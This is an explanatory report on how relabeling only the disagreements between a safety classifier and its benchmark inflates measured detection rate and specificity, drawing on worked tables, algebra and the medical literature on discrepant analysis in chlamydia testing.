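# Verification bias in safety classifier evaluation: what happens when only the disagreements are relabeled

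## Safety classifiers, imperfect labels and the practice of rechecking errors

Verification bias is an error in measured accuracy that arises when whether or how an item is checked depends on the output of the test under study. The term comes from medicine, where doctors tend to order the definitive examination for patients whose quick test came back positive. The same error can affect evaluations of AI safety classifiers. For example, a developer runs a classifier on a benchmark, rechecks the labels only for the items it apparently got wrong, corrects the mistaken ones and reports a better score.

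A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a model that labels a prompt or a response as harmful or safe, usually so that harmful ones can be blocked. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that checks a user's prompt before it reaches the chatbot and returns a verdict, a category of harm and a confidence score. The application can then block the prompt, log it or send it to a person. A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak judge takes the request and the response and classifies whether the attack obtained a harmful answer. Researchers rely on such judges because experts cannot read thousands of responses for every study.

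Mistakes in these tools carry over into other results. A judge that counts a useless answer as a success inflates the attack's reported success rate, as Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out. Safety scores also guide decisions about deployment, according to Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*

### How a benchmark scores a classifier

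A benchmark is a collection of items, each with a reference label that records it as harmful or safe. The evaluator runs the classifier on every item and sorts the results into four cells by label and prediction. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, 200 of them labeled "harmful" (these counts are invented but not unusual).

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
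| Classifier flags the prompt | 170 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 210 |
| Classifier lets it through | 30 (false negatives) | 760 (true negatives) | 790 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 170 of 200, or 85%. It is called sensitivity in medicine and recall in machine learning. The false-negative rate is the remaining 15%. Specificity is the share of safe items that the classifier lets through, here 760 of 800, or 95%, and the false-positive rate is the remaining 5%.

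Precision starts from the flags instead: of the 210 prompts the classifier flagged, 170 carry the label "harmful", which gives 81%. The F1 score combines precision and detection rate in a single number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 170}{2 \times 170 + 40 + 30} = 82.9\%$$

The 760 true negatives appear nowhere in that formula, so F1 gives no credit for the safe prompts a classifier leaves alone.

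Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. If the same classifier, with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity, screened 10,000 requests of which only 100 were harmful, it would flag 85 harmful requests and 495 safe ones, and its precision would drop to about 15%. Hall, Kea and Wang (2019), in *Recognising Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests Part 1*, make the same point about rapid HIV tests: a positive result is less likely to be correct in a hospital where few patients have the virus. Accuracy can be high even when precision is low. One of the judges that Mu tested matched the human labels on 85.5% of 330 responses, but its precision was only 64.7%, because just 73 of the responses counted as successful jailbreaks.

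All of these formulas treat the reference label as the truth. Mu writes "agreement" rather than "correctness" because the human labels may contain errors.

### Why harm labels are often wrong or disputed

Labeling is expensive, so many items are labeled by only one person. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, an evaluation of jailbreak defenses by the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had five in-house experts label 600 responses, with one expert per response. A second expert then labeled a fifth of the sample to estimate how consistent the labels were, and they reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.80.

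Cohen's kappa measures how much two labelers agree beyond chance. It is defined as $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa falls when one label dominates, even if the rate of agreement stays the same. Two people who agree on 93% of items have a kappa of 0.78 if each marks a fifth of the items harmful, but only 0.26 if each marks one in twenty. For this reason, *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), a study of how models judge arguments, uses a different agreement statistic where nearly all the items belong to one class. A low kappa on a benchmark with few harmful items may therefore be a poor measure of how careful the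 labelers were.

Adding more readers does not resolve every disagreement, because the rules leave gaps. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trace disagreement over safety labels to misread tasks, ambiguous policies and real differences in values. They studied a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people who were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Some raters misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even where the reply was fine. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The experts labeled those replies "safe", but the policy did not say whether changing the subject was good enough, so it is hard to call the objectors wrong. Language models also disagree. When the same team had five of them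 label items from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20% of the items.

It also matters whether a label describes the prompt, the response or the whole exchange. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares the harm label of a prompt with two people's judgments of the whole exchange, on 1,050 prompt-and-response pairs. The prompt label matched one person 61% of the time and the other 57%, mostly because models had given safe replies to malicious prompts. A correct prompt label can therefore be the wrong standard for evaluating a jailbreak judge. Clear instructions help annotators label the right thing. The annotators for *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) were told to score only the response and to put borderline cases in a middle band, where a second review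 could pick them up.

Labels are least reliable on borderline prompts. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset. The new labels matched the old ones on 72% of the prompts, and the new annotators agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.55). The team had picked prompts to which an ensemble of classifiers assigned a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, so the remaining 28% is not an estimate of the error rate of the whole dataset. The old labels were also not always the mistaken ones. Given the kappa of 0.55, two careful people would probably disagree about a fair number of these prompts.

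### Rechecking only the disagreements

A team that knows all this and sees a disappointing score will naturally look at the errors. Disagreement-only relabeling turns that look into a scoring procedure:

1. Run the classifier on the benchmark and compare each output with the reference label.
2. Set aside the items on which the two differ.
3. Give those items to a resolver, who may be a person, a panel or another model, to decide the final label. This further review is called adjudication.
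4. Change the reference label wherever the resolver sides with the classifier, and leave every other label as it was.
5. Recompute the scores.

In the example above, the classifier and the label disagree on 70 prompts. Suppose the resolver finds that 12 of the 30 apparent misses were harmless and 10 of the 40 apparent false alarms were harmful. The counts become 180 true positives, 30 false positives, 18 false negatives and 772 true negatives. The detection rate rises from 85% to 90.9%, specificity from 95% to 96.3%, and F1 from 82.9% to 88.2%. No verdict by the resolver could have lowered any of these figures. Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis and have argued over it since the 1990s.

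Reviewing only the 70 disagreements takes a fraction of the work of reviewing all 1,000 items, and the team wants to read its classifier's errors anyway. Some of the labels it finds are also absurd. HaloGuard's developers list "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination" among the prompts that a benchmark had marked harmful. Few people would count letting those through as an error.

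*GLiGuard* (2026) examines a sample of its classifier's errors on five benchmarks and finds prompts labeled "safe" that arguably should have been flagged. It infers that the true false-positive rate is lower than the raw scores indicate. That may well be right, but the inference also assumes that the benchmarks contain few safe prompts that both the label and the classifier wrongly mark as harmful. Such prompts are also false positives, but they are counted as correct classifications, so an error analysis does not examine them.

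Benchmark builders also recheck only the disagreements. For *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of how well models recognize mental health crises, a board-certified psychologist reviewed the 131 of 600 test items on which the human labels differed from the outputs of GPT and Claude models. HaloGuard's developers rechecked 1,420 of their classifier's failures, and Timm and colleagues relabeled the 84 responses on which their judge and their experts disagreed.

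Adjudicating disagreements does not necessarily favor a classifier. For the benchmark in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people labeled every post independently, and a third settled the 293 disagreements that remained after the two had discussed them. No classifier influenced which labels were reviewed, so the selection could not favor one. The two annotators may still have made some of the same mistakes.

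### Four biases

Medical statisticians have names for the ways a flawed reference distorts measured accuracy. In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) also work out whether each distortion raises or lowers the measured accuracy. Four of their categories matter for safety classifiers.

Imperfect-reference bias arises when the reference label is wrong. Its direction depends on whether the classifier tends to make the same mistakes. If a tired annotator hits the wrong key, the error is unrelated to the classifier's own mistakes. The classifier usually gets the item right but is marked wrong, so the measured rates come out too low. But if a request for malware is wrapped in a short story, the annotator may see only a story and mark it safe, and the classifier may let it through for the same reason. The benchmark then records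 a correct answer, and shared errors like this push the measured rates up. Kohn and colleagues consider such correlated mistakes the more common case and give an example from whooping cough. Of 27 patients who had the disease, a genetic test detected 10, a detection rate of 37%. Measured against bacterial culture, which had found only 8 of the 27, the same test appeared to detect 62.5%, because it caught 5 of those 8.

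Partial verification bias arises when some items are never checked and drop out of the calculation. A platform might send human reviewers mainly the messages that its classifier flagged, and then compute the detection rate from the reviewed messages alone. This leaves out most of the harmful messages that the classifier missed, so the detection rate looks too high. It also leaves out most of the safe messages that the classifier correctly let through, so specificity looks too low. An extreme medical case is a study of abdominal pain as a sign of appendicitis that included only children who had had their appendix removed. Pain on the lower right side appeared in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without it, which mostly shows that children rarely had the operation without that pain.

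Differential verification bias arises when every item is checked, but the method of checking depends on the classifier's output. Suppose experts review each response that a judge flags as a jailbreak, while every other response gets its label from a single crowd worker. If the judge flags a subtly harmful answer, the experts confirm it, and it counts as a true positive. If the judge misses the same answer, the crowd worker may well miss it too, and it then counts as a true negative. According to Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using the better method only for positive results inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

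Incorporation bias arises when the classifier's output helps determine the label treated as correct. In its crude form, the final label is a majority vote among two annotators and the classifier under test. A milder form occurs when a reviewer can see the classifier's output while deciding on the label. Both forms raise the measured rates. Kohn and colleagues count both as incorporation bias, whereas Pavlou and colleagues treat the unblinded reviewer as a separate problem.

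Disagreement-only relabeling is meant to correct imperfect-reference bias, but it corrects only the wrong labels that lowered the classifier's score and leaves the errors that the classifier and the labels share. It also introduces differential verification, because the disputed items get the resolver's judgment while the rest keep their original labels. It involves partial verification in the loose sense that the resolver never reviews most of the benchmark. But the unchecked items stay in the calculation, so the detection rate and specificity both rise, instead of following the textbook pattern of a higher detection rate and a lower specificity.

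Relabeling only the disagreements also introduces an easily overlooked form of incorporation bias. A wrong label is rechecked only if the classifier disagrees with it, so it remains uncorrected when the classifier makes the same mistake. Hiding the classifier's output from the resolver, as Timm and colleagues did, keeps that output from influencing the resolver's decision but does not change which items the resolver reviews.

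The corrected score may still be the better one. If the resolver in the example judged well, the raw score counted 22 correct classifications as errors, and the corrected 90.9% could be closer to the classifier's real detection rate than the raw 85%. It could also be further off, depending on how many of the 930 prompts that nobody rechecked have both a wrong label and a wrong classification.

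## What arithmetic shows about relabeling only the disagreements

If the classifier and the benchmark share any errors, the corrected 90.9% in the worked example is too high. Simple algebra gives the size of the excess.

Even if the resolver is perfect and gives every disputed item its true label, the errors that the classifier and the reference labels share survive, because nobody rechecks them. A shared miss is a harmful item that was labeled safe and that the classifier let through, so it enters the table as a safe item correctly let through. A shared false alarm is a safe item that was labeled harmful and that the classifier flagged, so it enters the table as a harmful item correctly caught.

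Let $D$ be the number of harmful items the classifier really detects and $M$ the number it really misses. Let $P$ be the number of safe items it lets through and $F$ the number it flags. Write $m$ for the shared misses and $f$ for the shared false alarms. After a perfect resolver has settled every disagreement, the scores are

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{D+f}{(D+f)+(M-m)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{P+m}{(P+m)+(F-f)}$$

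The true detection rate is $D/(D+M)$, and the true specificity is $P/(P+F)$. Shared false alarms are counted as catches and shared misses are left out of the misses, which can only raise the ratio of catches to misses and therefore the detection rate. Shared misses are also counted as safe items let through, and shared false alarms are left out of the errors on safe items, so specificity can only rise too. With a perfect resolver, neither score can come out below its true value. The proof only counts items, so it doesn't require the classifier and label to err independently.

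A few errors shared by the label and the classifier can make the corrected detection rate several points too high. Relabeling left the example with 180 catches and 18 misses. Suppose that 7 of the 760 prompts that both the label and the classifier called safe were in fact harmful, and that there were no shared false alarms. The true detection rate would be 180 of 205, or 87.8%, which is closer to the raw 85% than to the corrected 90.9%. With 14 such prompts, fewer than 2% of the 760, the true rate would be 84.9%, slightly below the raw rate. The evaluator cannot determine whether the number is 0, 7 or 14 by rereading the 70 disagreements.

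### The same result in terms of rates

Prevalence, written $\pi$, is the share of items that are truly harmful. Let $Se$ and $Sp$ be the classifier's true detection rate and specificity, and $Se_R$ and $Sp_R$ those of the reference labels. Let $u$ be the share of all items that are shared misses and $v$ the share that are shared false alarms. Before any relabeling, the scores are

$$Se_{\text{raw}} = \frac{\pi(Se+Se_R-1)+u+v}{\pi Se_R+(1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)}$$

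$$Sp_{\text{raw}} = \frac{(1-\pi)(Sp+Sp_R-1)+u+v}{(1-\pi)Sp_R+\pi(1-Se_R)}$$

After a perfect resolver has settled the disagreements, they become

$$Se_{\text{relabeled}} = \frac{\pi Se+v}{\pi+v-u}, \qquad Sp_{\text{relabeled}} = \frac{(1-\pi)Sp+u}{1-\pi+u-v}$$

If the classifier and the labels err independently within the harmful items and within the safe ones, the accuracies determine the shared errors:

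$$u=\pi(1-Se)(1-Se_R), \qquad v=(1-\pi)(1-Sp)(1-Sp_R)$$

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive equivalent raw scores and add a covariance for each class of items to account for dependence. In this report's notation, $u$ becomes $\pi[(1-Se)(1-Se_R)+\xi]$ and $v$ becomes $(1-\pi)[(1-Sp)(1-Sp_R)+\varepsilon]$. A positive $\xi$ or $\varepsilon$ means that the classifier errs on mislabeled items more often than it would if the two kinds of error were independent.

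When errors are independent, the raw scores of any useful classifier are either too low or exact. Positive covariance raises them and can push them above the true values. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, tracked reference errors cell by cell, without assuming independence, and similarly concluded that raw scores can be too high or too low. Resolved scores are always higher than raw ones, but neither is guaranteed to be closer to the truth.

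### Table A: independent errors

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 items, 400 of them truly harmful. Its labels are correct for 90% of the harmful items and 90% of the safe ones. The classifier detects 80% of the harmful items and lets through 90% of the safe ones, and its errors are independent of the labels' errors.

**Table A**

| | Harmful items | Safe items |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and label both right | 288 | 486 |
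| Classifier right, label wrong | 32 | 54 |
| Classifier wrong, label right | 72 | 54 |
| Both wrong (shared error) | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 400 | 600 |

The classifier flags 294 of the 420 items labeled harmful, for a raw detection rate of 70.0%. It lets through 494 of the 580 items labeled safe, for a raw specificity of 85.2%. The raw detection rate is ten points too low, mainly because 54 of the 126 apparent misses are safe items that were mislabeled as harmful and that the classifier rightly let through.

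A perfect resolver reviews the 212 disagreements and changes 86 labels. The detection rate becomes 326 of 398, or 81.9%, and specificity becomes 548 of 602, or 91.0%. Both are still too high, but by only one or two points, and they give a much better idea of the classifier than the raw scores do.

But independence does not guarantee that relabeling improves the estimate. Suppose the labels never call a safe item harmful but miss 10% of the harmful ones. The raw detection rate is exactly right, at 288 of 360, or 80%. Relabeling the disagreements raises it to 320 of 392, or 81.6%.

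The distortion is larger when harm is rare. With the same accuracies as in Table A, but 10,000 items of which only 200 are harmful, the classifier catches 160 of the harmful items. The much larger pool of safe items now produces 98 false alarms shared by the classifier and the labels, and each counts as a correct detection. The raw detection rate is only 20.9%, because the labels wrongly call 980 safe items harmful and the classifier calls most of those safe. Relabeling the disagreements perfectly raises the rate to 87.8%. That is much closer to the true 80%, but a third of the items counted as harmful are still safe.

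### Table B: shared errors

Now suppose the classifier and the labels tend to be wrong on the same items, with all the true accuracies unchanged. The classifier misses 30 of the 40 harmful items labeled safe and flags 36 of the 60 safe items labeled harmful.

**Table B**

| | Harmful items | Safe items |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and label both right | 310 | 516 |
| Classifier right, label wrong | 10 | 24 |
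| Classifier wrong, label right | 50 | 24 |
| Both wrong (shared error) | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 400 | 600 |

The raw detection rate is 346 of 420, or 82.4%, and raw specificity is 546 of 580, or 94.1%. Both already overstate the classifier's performance. A perfect resolver reviews the 108 disagreements and finds 34 wrong labels. Correcting them raises the detection rate to 356 of 406, or 87.7%, and specificity to 570 of 594, or 96.0%.

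| | Detection rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True value in both tables | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Table A, raw | 70.0% | 85.2% |
| Table A, relabeled | 81.9% | 91.0% |
| Table B, raw | 82.4% | 94.1% |
| Table B, relabeled | 87.7% | 96.0% |

Every correction in Table B was right, but each one made the estimate worse. In the raw score, 34 label errors that counted against the classifier had partly offset 66 that counted in its favor. The resolver removed the 34 and left the 66 in place.

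Each shared error adds one item to the numerators of both the raw detection rate and raw specificity, and leaves the denominators unchanged. For this benchmark and classifier, the raw detection rate is too high once there are more than 56 shared errors, and raw specificity is too high once there are more than 42. Table A has 14 and Table B has 66. Above those thresholds, relabeling can only make the scores less accurate, because it never lowers them. It can also make a score less accurate with fewer shared errors. With 19 shared misses and 21 shared false alarms, the raw detection rate is 76.2%, which is 3.8 points too low, and the relabeled rate is 84.8%, which is 4.8 points too high.

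### Why a classifier and its benchmark might share errors

In Table B, the correlation between the classifier's errors and the labels' errors is about 0.46 among harmful items and 0.56 among safe ones. This is substantial but not extreme, and there are good reasons to expect some correlation.

Developers often train and test on data from the same source. If annotators consistently mistook sarcastic hyperbole for a threat, the mistake would appear in both the training and test data. A classifier would learn to flag hyperbole, and the test labels would count those flags as correct. A model cannot learn random labeling errors, so those mostly lower its score.

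*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a study of classifiers trained on machine-written labels, supports this. Its test labels came from the same generator as its training labels and so had the same kind of error. A model from another family labeled every test item, including those where the classifier matched the test label, which a review of only the disagreements would have skipped. The model's labels differed from 37 of the 1,065 test labels, or 3.5%. By the study's estimate, purely random errors in the training labels at that rate would lower the classifier's accuracy by about 0.1 points, while confusions between similar categories would lower it by 1.3 points because the classifier learns systematic mistakes.

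Pooling datasets does not necessarily help. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) draws on nine safety datasets, including WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, and relabels the items with three language models from different companies. Where all three models agreed on the verdict and the category of harm, the team accepted the label, which settled 20,133 items. Only the items on which the models disagreed went to further judges. Using models from three companies should filter out errors specific to one company's models. But a mistake that all three make enters the data without further review, and a guardrail built on a similar model may well make the same mistake.

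Language models seem to share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In one striking case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Safety labels usually have only two values, so two wrong labels for the same item always match. How often both models fail on the same item therefore matters more for a guardrail, and this pair both failed on about 22% of all the questions.

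*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The first explanation it suggests is that the companies train on much of the same internet text. The figures probably overstate the problem, because errors measured against the same outcome correlate somewhat even if the forecasters have nothing in common. Neither study measured guardrails against benchmark labels, so they make the situation in Table B plausible but don't show how common it is.

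### Any resolver raises the score

So far we have assumed a perfect resolver, but the score can improve even if the resolver makes mistakes. Relabeling can turn a disagreement between classifier and label into an agreement, but never the reverse, because nobody reviews the agreements. A false positive relabeled "harmful" becomes a true positive, and a false negative relabeled "safe" becomes a true negative. Detection rate, specificity, precision, F1 and overall agreement can therefore rise or stay the same, but cannot fall.

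Relabeling only the disagreements raises the classifier's scores even if the resolver in Table A is replaced by a coin flip, which adds no information about any item. The classifier flagged 86 items labeled safe, and on average the coin relabels 43 of them as harmful. The classifier also let through 126 items labeled harmful, and on average the coin relabels 63 of them as safe. The detection rate is then 337 of 400, or 84.25%, and specificity is 557 of 600, or 92.8%. Both are higher than the true values and the scores that the perfect resolver produced.

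Relabeling only the disagreements can raise scores even when the classifier is worthless. On a benchmark with equal numbers of items labeled harmful and safe, a classifier that flags half the items at random scores 50% on both measures. If a coin flip then decides the label of each item where the classifier and the benchmark disagree, both scores rise to 75%.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests, makes the same point about coins and works through an invented study of 220 patients, 51 of whom have the disease. The new test and the older comparison test disagree on 9 patients, and a perfect resolver shows that the new test is right on 8 of them. Relabeling those 9 patients raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, but both tests are wrong about 7 of the 211 patients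 on whom they agree.

The FDA advises against calculating sensitivity and specificity from the revised counts, but doing so shows that relabeling can make one estimate more accurate and the other less accurate. Measured against the older test, the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 90.9%. Relabeling raises that to 97.8%, further from the true value of 86.3%. Apparent specificity rises from 97.2% to 100%, which is closer to the true value of 99.4%.

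Perfect scores deserve particular suspicion when only the disagreements were relabeled. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*, a study of a test for two pneumonia-causing bacteria, reports that retesting the three discordant specimens raised sensitivity for one bacterium from 91% to 100% and specificity from 96% to 100%. But the number of positive results from the new test also rose, from 12 in the original table to 14 in the revised one, so something besides the reference results must have changed.

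### Resolvers that make mistakes

Relabeled scores are guaranteed not to fall below the true scores only if the resolver is perfect. With an imperfect resolver, a score still cannot drop below its raw value, but it can stay below the true one. For instance, if the resolver upholds every reference label, the scores in Table A remain at 70.0% and 85.2%.

The kind of mistake matters as much as the number. Here is what several resolvers would do to Table A, where the true values are 80% and 90%:

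| Resolver | Detection rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Always upholds the label | 70.0% | 85.2% |
| Perfect | 81.9% | 91.0% |
| Coin | 84.25% | 92.8% |
| Calls every disputed item harmful | 75.1% | 100% |
| Calls every disputed item safe | 100% | 87.8% |
| Always sides with the classifier | 100% | 100% |

An overcautious resolver counts all the classifier's false alarms as correct detections, but it also counts every apparent miss as real, including the 54 items that were safe, so the detection rate stays too low. A lenient resolver does the reverse.

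Subtil and colleagues explore a less extreme case. Their new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 10% of patients have the disease. The reference test and the resolver each detect only 60% of cases but correctly classify 95% of healthy people, and all errors are independent. Putting those values into their formulas gives a sensitivity of 55.7% before relabeling and 93.75% after. Specificity rises from 86.4% to 89.5%, slightly below the true 90% because the resolver misses so many cases. Among 10,000 patients, the new test would correctly detect 360 cases that the reference missed, and the resolver would miss 144 of those, leaving them counted as false positives.

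In most of the range they examined around those values, relabeling came closer to the truth than either the raw comparison or two fixed rules for combining the reference and the resolver, which fits Table A. But this result depends on independent errors. When they let the new test's errors correlate with the reference's, the best method changed with the strength and direction of the correlation. They kept the resolver's errors independent throughout, which is a generous assumption if the resolver is a language model with a similar background to the classifier's.

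Resolvers that share the classifier's blind spots move the scores toward the bottom row of the table, and those that share the labels' blind spots move them toward the top row. A second model's agreement with the resolver does not show which is happening. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, had a second model recheck 40 decisions, and it agreed with all 40. The paper calls this agreement rather than verification, since both models could be making the same error. Forty agreements are also consistent with a disagreement rate of up to about 7%. Some arms of the study contributed no rejected items to the sample, so mistaken rejections in those arms went unchecked. As the overcautious and lenient resolvers show, errors in one direction can lower one score while inflating the other.

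### Rechecking only the apparent misses

Some teams review only one kind of disagreement. For example, a developer worried about a low detection rate may review the apparent misses but not the apparent false alarms.

In Table A, a perfect review of the 126 apparent misses finds that 54 are safe. The detection rate rises to 294 of 366, or 80.3%, which is almost exactly right. Specificity rises only to 548 of 634, or 86.4%, because the 32 harmful items that the classifier caught but that were mislabeled as safe still count as false alarms. In Table B, the same review gives a detection rate of 87.4% and a specificity of 94.4%, both too high.

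The good result in Table A is partly luck. Under one-sided review, even a perfect resolver no longer guarantees that the measured detection rate is at least the true one. Suppose the classifier catches all 40 of the harmful items that the labels miss and flags none of the benign items that are wrongly labeled "harmful". It detects 320 of the 400 harmful items, a true rate of 80%, but only 280 of those 320 are labeled "harmful". A perfect review of its apparent misses leaves 80 genuine ones. The measured detection rate is then 280 out of 360, or 77.8%, because the calculation leaves out the 40 harmful items that the classifier caught and the labels missed.

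Reviewing both kinds of disagreement can have nearly the same effect as reviewing only one. When *HaloGuard 1.0*'s developers adjudicated their classifier's failures, they judged 77% of the apparent misses to be mislabeled but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. At those rates, relabeling would remove about 23 of the 30 misses and one of the 40 false alarms in the earlier example of 1,000 prompts. The detection rate would rise from 85% to about 96%, while specificity would barely change.

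That lopsidedness may accurately reflect the labels. The developers say the benchmark systematically marks harmless content as harmful, and their examples are convincing. But they also found that almost all of their classifier's apparent false alarms were real false alarms, so the benchmark and the classifier both tend to call safe prompts harmful. When both do so on the same prompt, reviewers never see the shared false alarm, and it counts as a correct detection in the score.

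### What happens to rankings

A relabeled benchmark may not rank classifiers correctly, because these errors may not affect them all alike. Menten and Lesaffre (2015) point out in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* that an imperfect reference can bias the difference between two tests as well as each test's own score. This can happen even before any relabeling, and relabeling the disagreements of one classifier adds another bias.

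Suppose a developer corrects the labels in Table A wherever its own classifier disagreed with them, then publishes the improved benchmark. Fourteen wrong labels remain, and the developer's classifier agrees with every one of them. A rival that gets those items right loses points for it. Let the rival be slightly better, with a true detection rate of 82% and a specificity of 91%, and let its errors be independent of everyone else's. On average the scores would be:

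| | True detection rate / specificity | On the original labels | On the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's classifier | 80.0% / 90.0% | 70.0% / 85.2% | 81.9% / 91.0% |
| Rival | 82.0% / 91.0% | 71.6% / 86.0% | 80.9% / 90.0% |

The original labels contain 100 errors and the corrected labels contain 14, yet only the original labels rank the classifiers correctly. The rival's scores on the corrected labels are close to the truth, but it falls behind because the remaining errors all favor its competitor.

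The gap is much wider with the shared errors of Table B. If the rival has the same true accuracies as the developer's classifier, 80% and 90%, and again errs independently, the developer's classifier leads by 12.4 points in detection rate on the original labels, although the two are equally good. The correction fixes a third of the wrong labels but widens this unfair lead to 13.9 points (87.7% to 73.8%).

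Letting each developer relabel its own disagreements does not make the comparison fair either. The classifiers in Tables A and B have identical true accuracies, but after perfect relabeling one has a measured detection rate of 81.9% and the other 87.7%. The classifier whose mistakes are more similar to the benchmark's gets the higher score.

A better way to rank two classifiers is to review every item on which they disagree with each other, regardless of the reference label. Items on which they agree cannot put either one ahead, because both are right or both are wrong. An accurate reviewer can determine from the disagreements which classifier catches more harmful items and which lets through more safe ones. Estimating how many harmful items both miss also requires reviewing items on which they agree, but a random sample of these can be enough if the calculation accounts for the sampling.

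## The dispute over discrepant analysis in medical testing

Medical laboratories relabeled disagreements long before safety classifiers existed. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) dates the practice to 1984 at the latest and lists studies of gonorrhea, tuberculosis, hepatitis C, herpes and several other infections that relied on it. But most of the argument about it concerned chlamydia.

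The traditional test for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted bacterial infection, was culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's specimen. If the bacterium grows, the patient almost certainly has the infection. But it often fails to grow, so culture misses many infected patients. Newer tests, such as the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), copy a stretch of the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to detect. These tests can find infections that culture misses, but each one counts as a false positive when culture is the reference standard.

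An imperfect reference can make a good test look poor. Hawkins and colleagues cite a hypothetical example, published by Valenstein in 1990, in which a test with a true sensitivity of 98% appears to have a sensitivity of 67.1%. To correct for this, laboratories sent the discordant specimens to a third test, the resolver, and recalculated the scores. Some retested only the specimens that were positive on the new test and negative by culture, because they expected culture to be wrong in those cases.

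### One study, three sensitivities

Alonzo and Pepe reanalyze data that Wu and colleagues published in 1991 on 324 men and women at clinics in China and Taiwan. The test was an enzyme immunoassay, which uses antibodies to detect molecules from the bacterium instead of copying its DNA. Culture found 23 infections, and the immunoassay caught 20 of them, for a sensitivity of 87.0%.

The two tests disagreed on ten specimens. Seven were positive only by immunoassay and three only by culture. PCR, used to resolve the disagreements, agreed with the immunoassay on four of the seven and one of the three. Relabeling those five specimens raises the immunoassay's sensitivity to 24 of 26, or 92.3%, and its specificity from 97.7% to 99.0%.

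But Wu's team had run PCR on every specimen, including the 294 that were negative on both other tests, and two of those were PCR-positive. Discrepant analysis doesn't use those two results. If they count as missed infections, sensitivity drops to 24 of 28, or 85.7%, which is lower than before any relabeling. Alonzo and Pepe prefer to count a patient as infected if either culture or PCR is positive. That also adds back one specimen that was culture-positive but PCR-negative, and sensitivity becomes 24 of 29, or 82.8%.

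There are so few infections that each one moves the estimate by about three points, which makes the unchecked specimens matter even more. If nine of the 294 (about 3%) had tested positive, sensitivity by Alonzo and Pepe's standard would have been 66.7%. A laboratory that retested only the ten discordant specimens would have reported 92.3% in either case.

Specificity is much less affected. Even if PCR had found the bacterium in half of the 294 specimens, specificity would still have been 98%. Precision is 24 of 27 under both discrepant analysis and Alonzo and Pepe's standard. It depends only on the specimens that were positive on the new test, and PCR had checked all of those except the ones that culture confirmed, which need no further check if culture's positive results are reliable.

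### The case against

The dispute began when Hadgu (1996) argued in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, published in *The Lancet*, that the procedure overstated the sensitivity and specificity of DNA tests for chlamydia. He wrote that the estimates would be too high even with a perfect resolver. According to Alonzo and Pepe, this was demonstrated with algebra and numerical examples by Hadgu in 1997, and by Miller and then Lipman and Astles in 1998. All four assumed a perfect resolver, so their result is the same as that of the counting argument in the previous section.

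Alonzo and Pepe also object that the new test's results help determine who counts as infected. Suppose a laboratory evaluates two new tests on the same specimens. The tests disagree with culture on different specimens, so the laboratory sends different specimens to the resolver for each test. The same patient could then count as infected in one evaluation and uninfected in the other. That makes it hard to say which definition of infection a sensitivity of 92.3% refers to. This objection would hold even if the bias were zero.

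This is a good objection, but it does not rule out every use of the new test's results. A laboratory may use them to choose which specimens to retest, as long as it retests some from every group and accounts for the selection in its calculation. But it cannot treat agreement between two fallible tests as proof that both are right.

### The defense

Defenders compared discrepant analysis with relying on culture alone, as laboratories would otherwise have done. In *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, Green, Black and Johnson (1998) found that under conditions typical of chlamydia testing, the bias in specificity was small and generally less than with culture alone. For sensitivity, the result depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100%.

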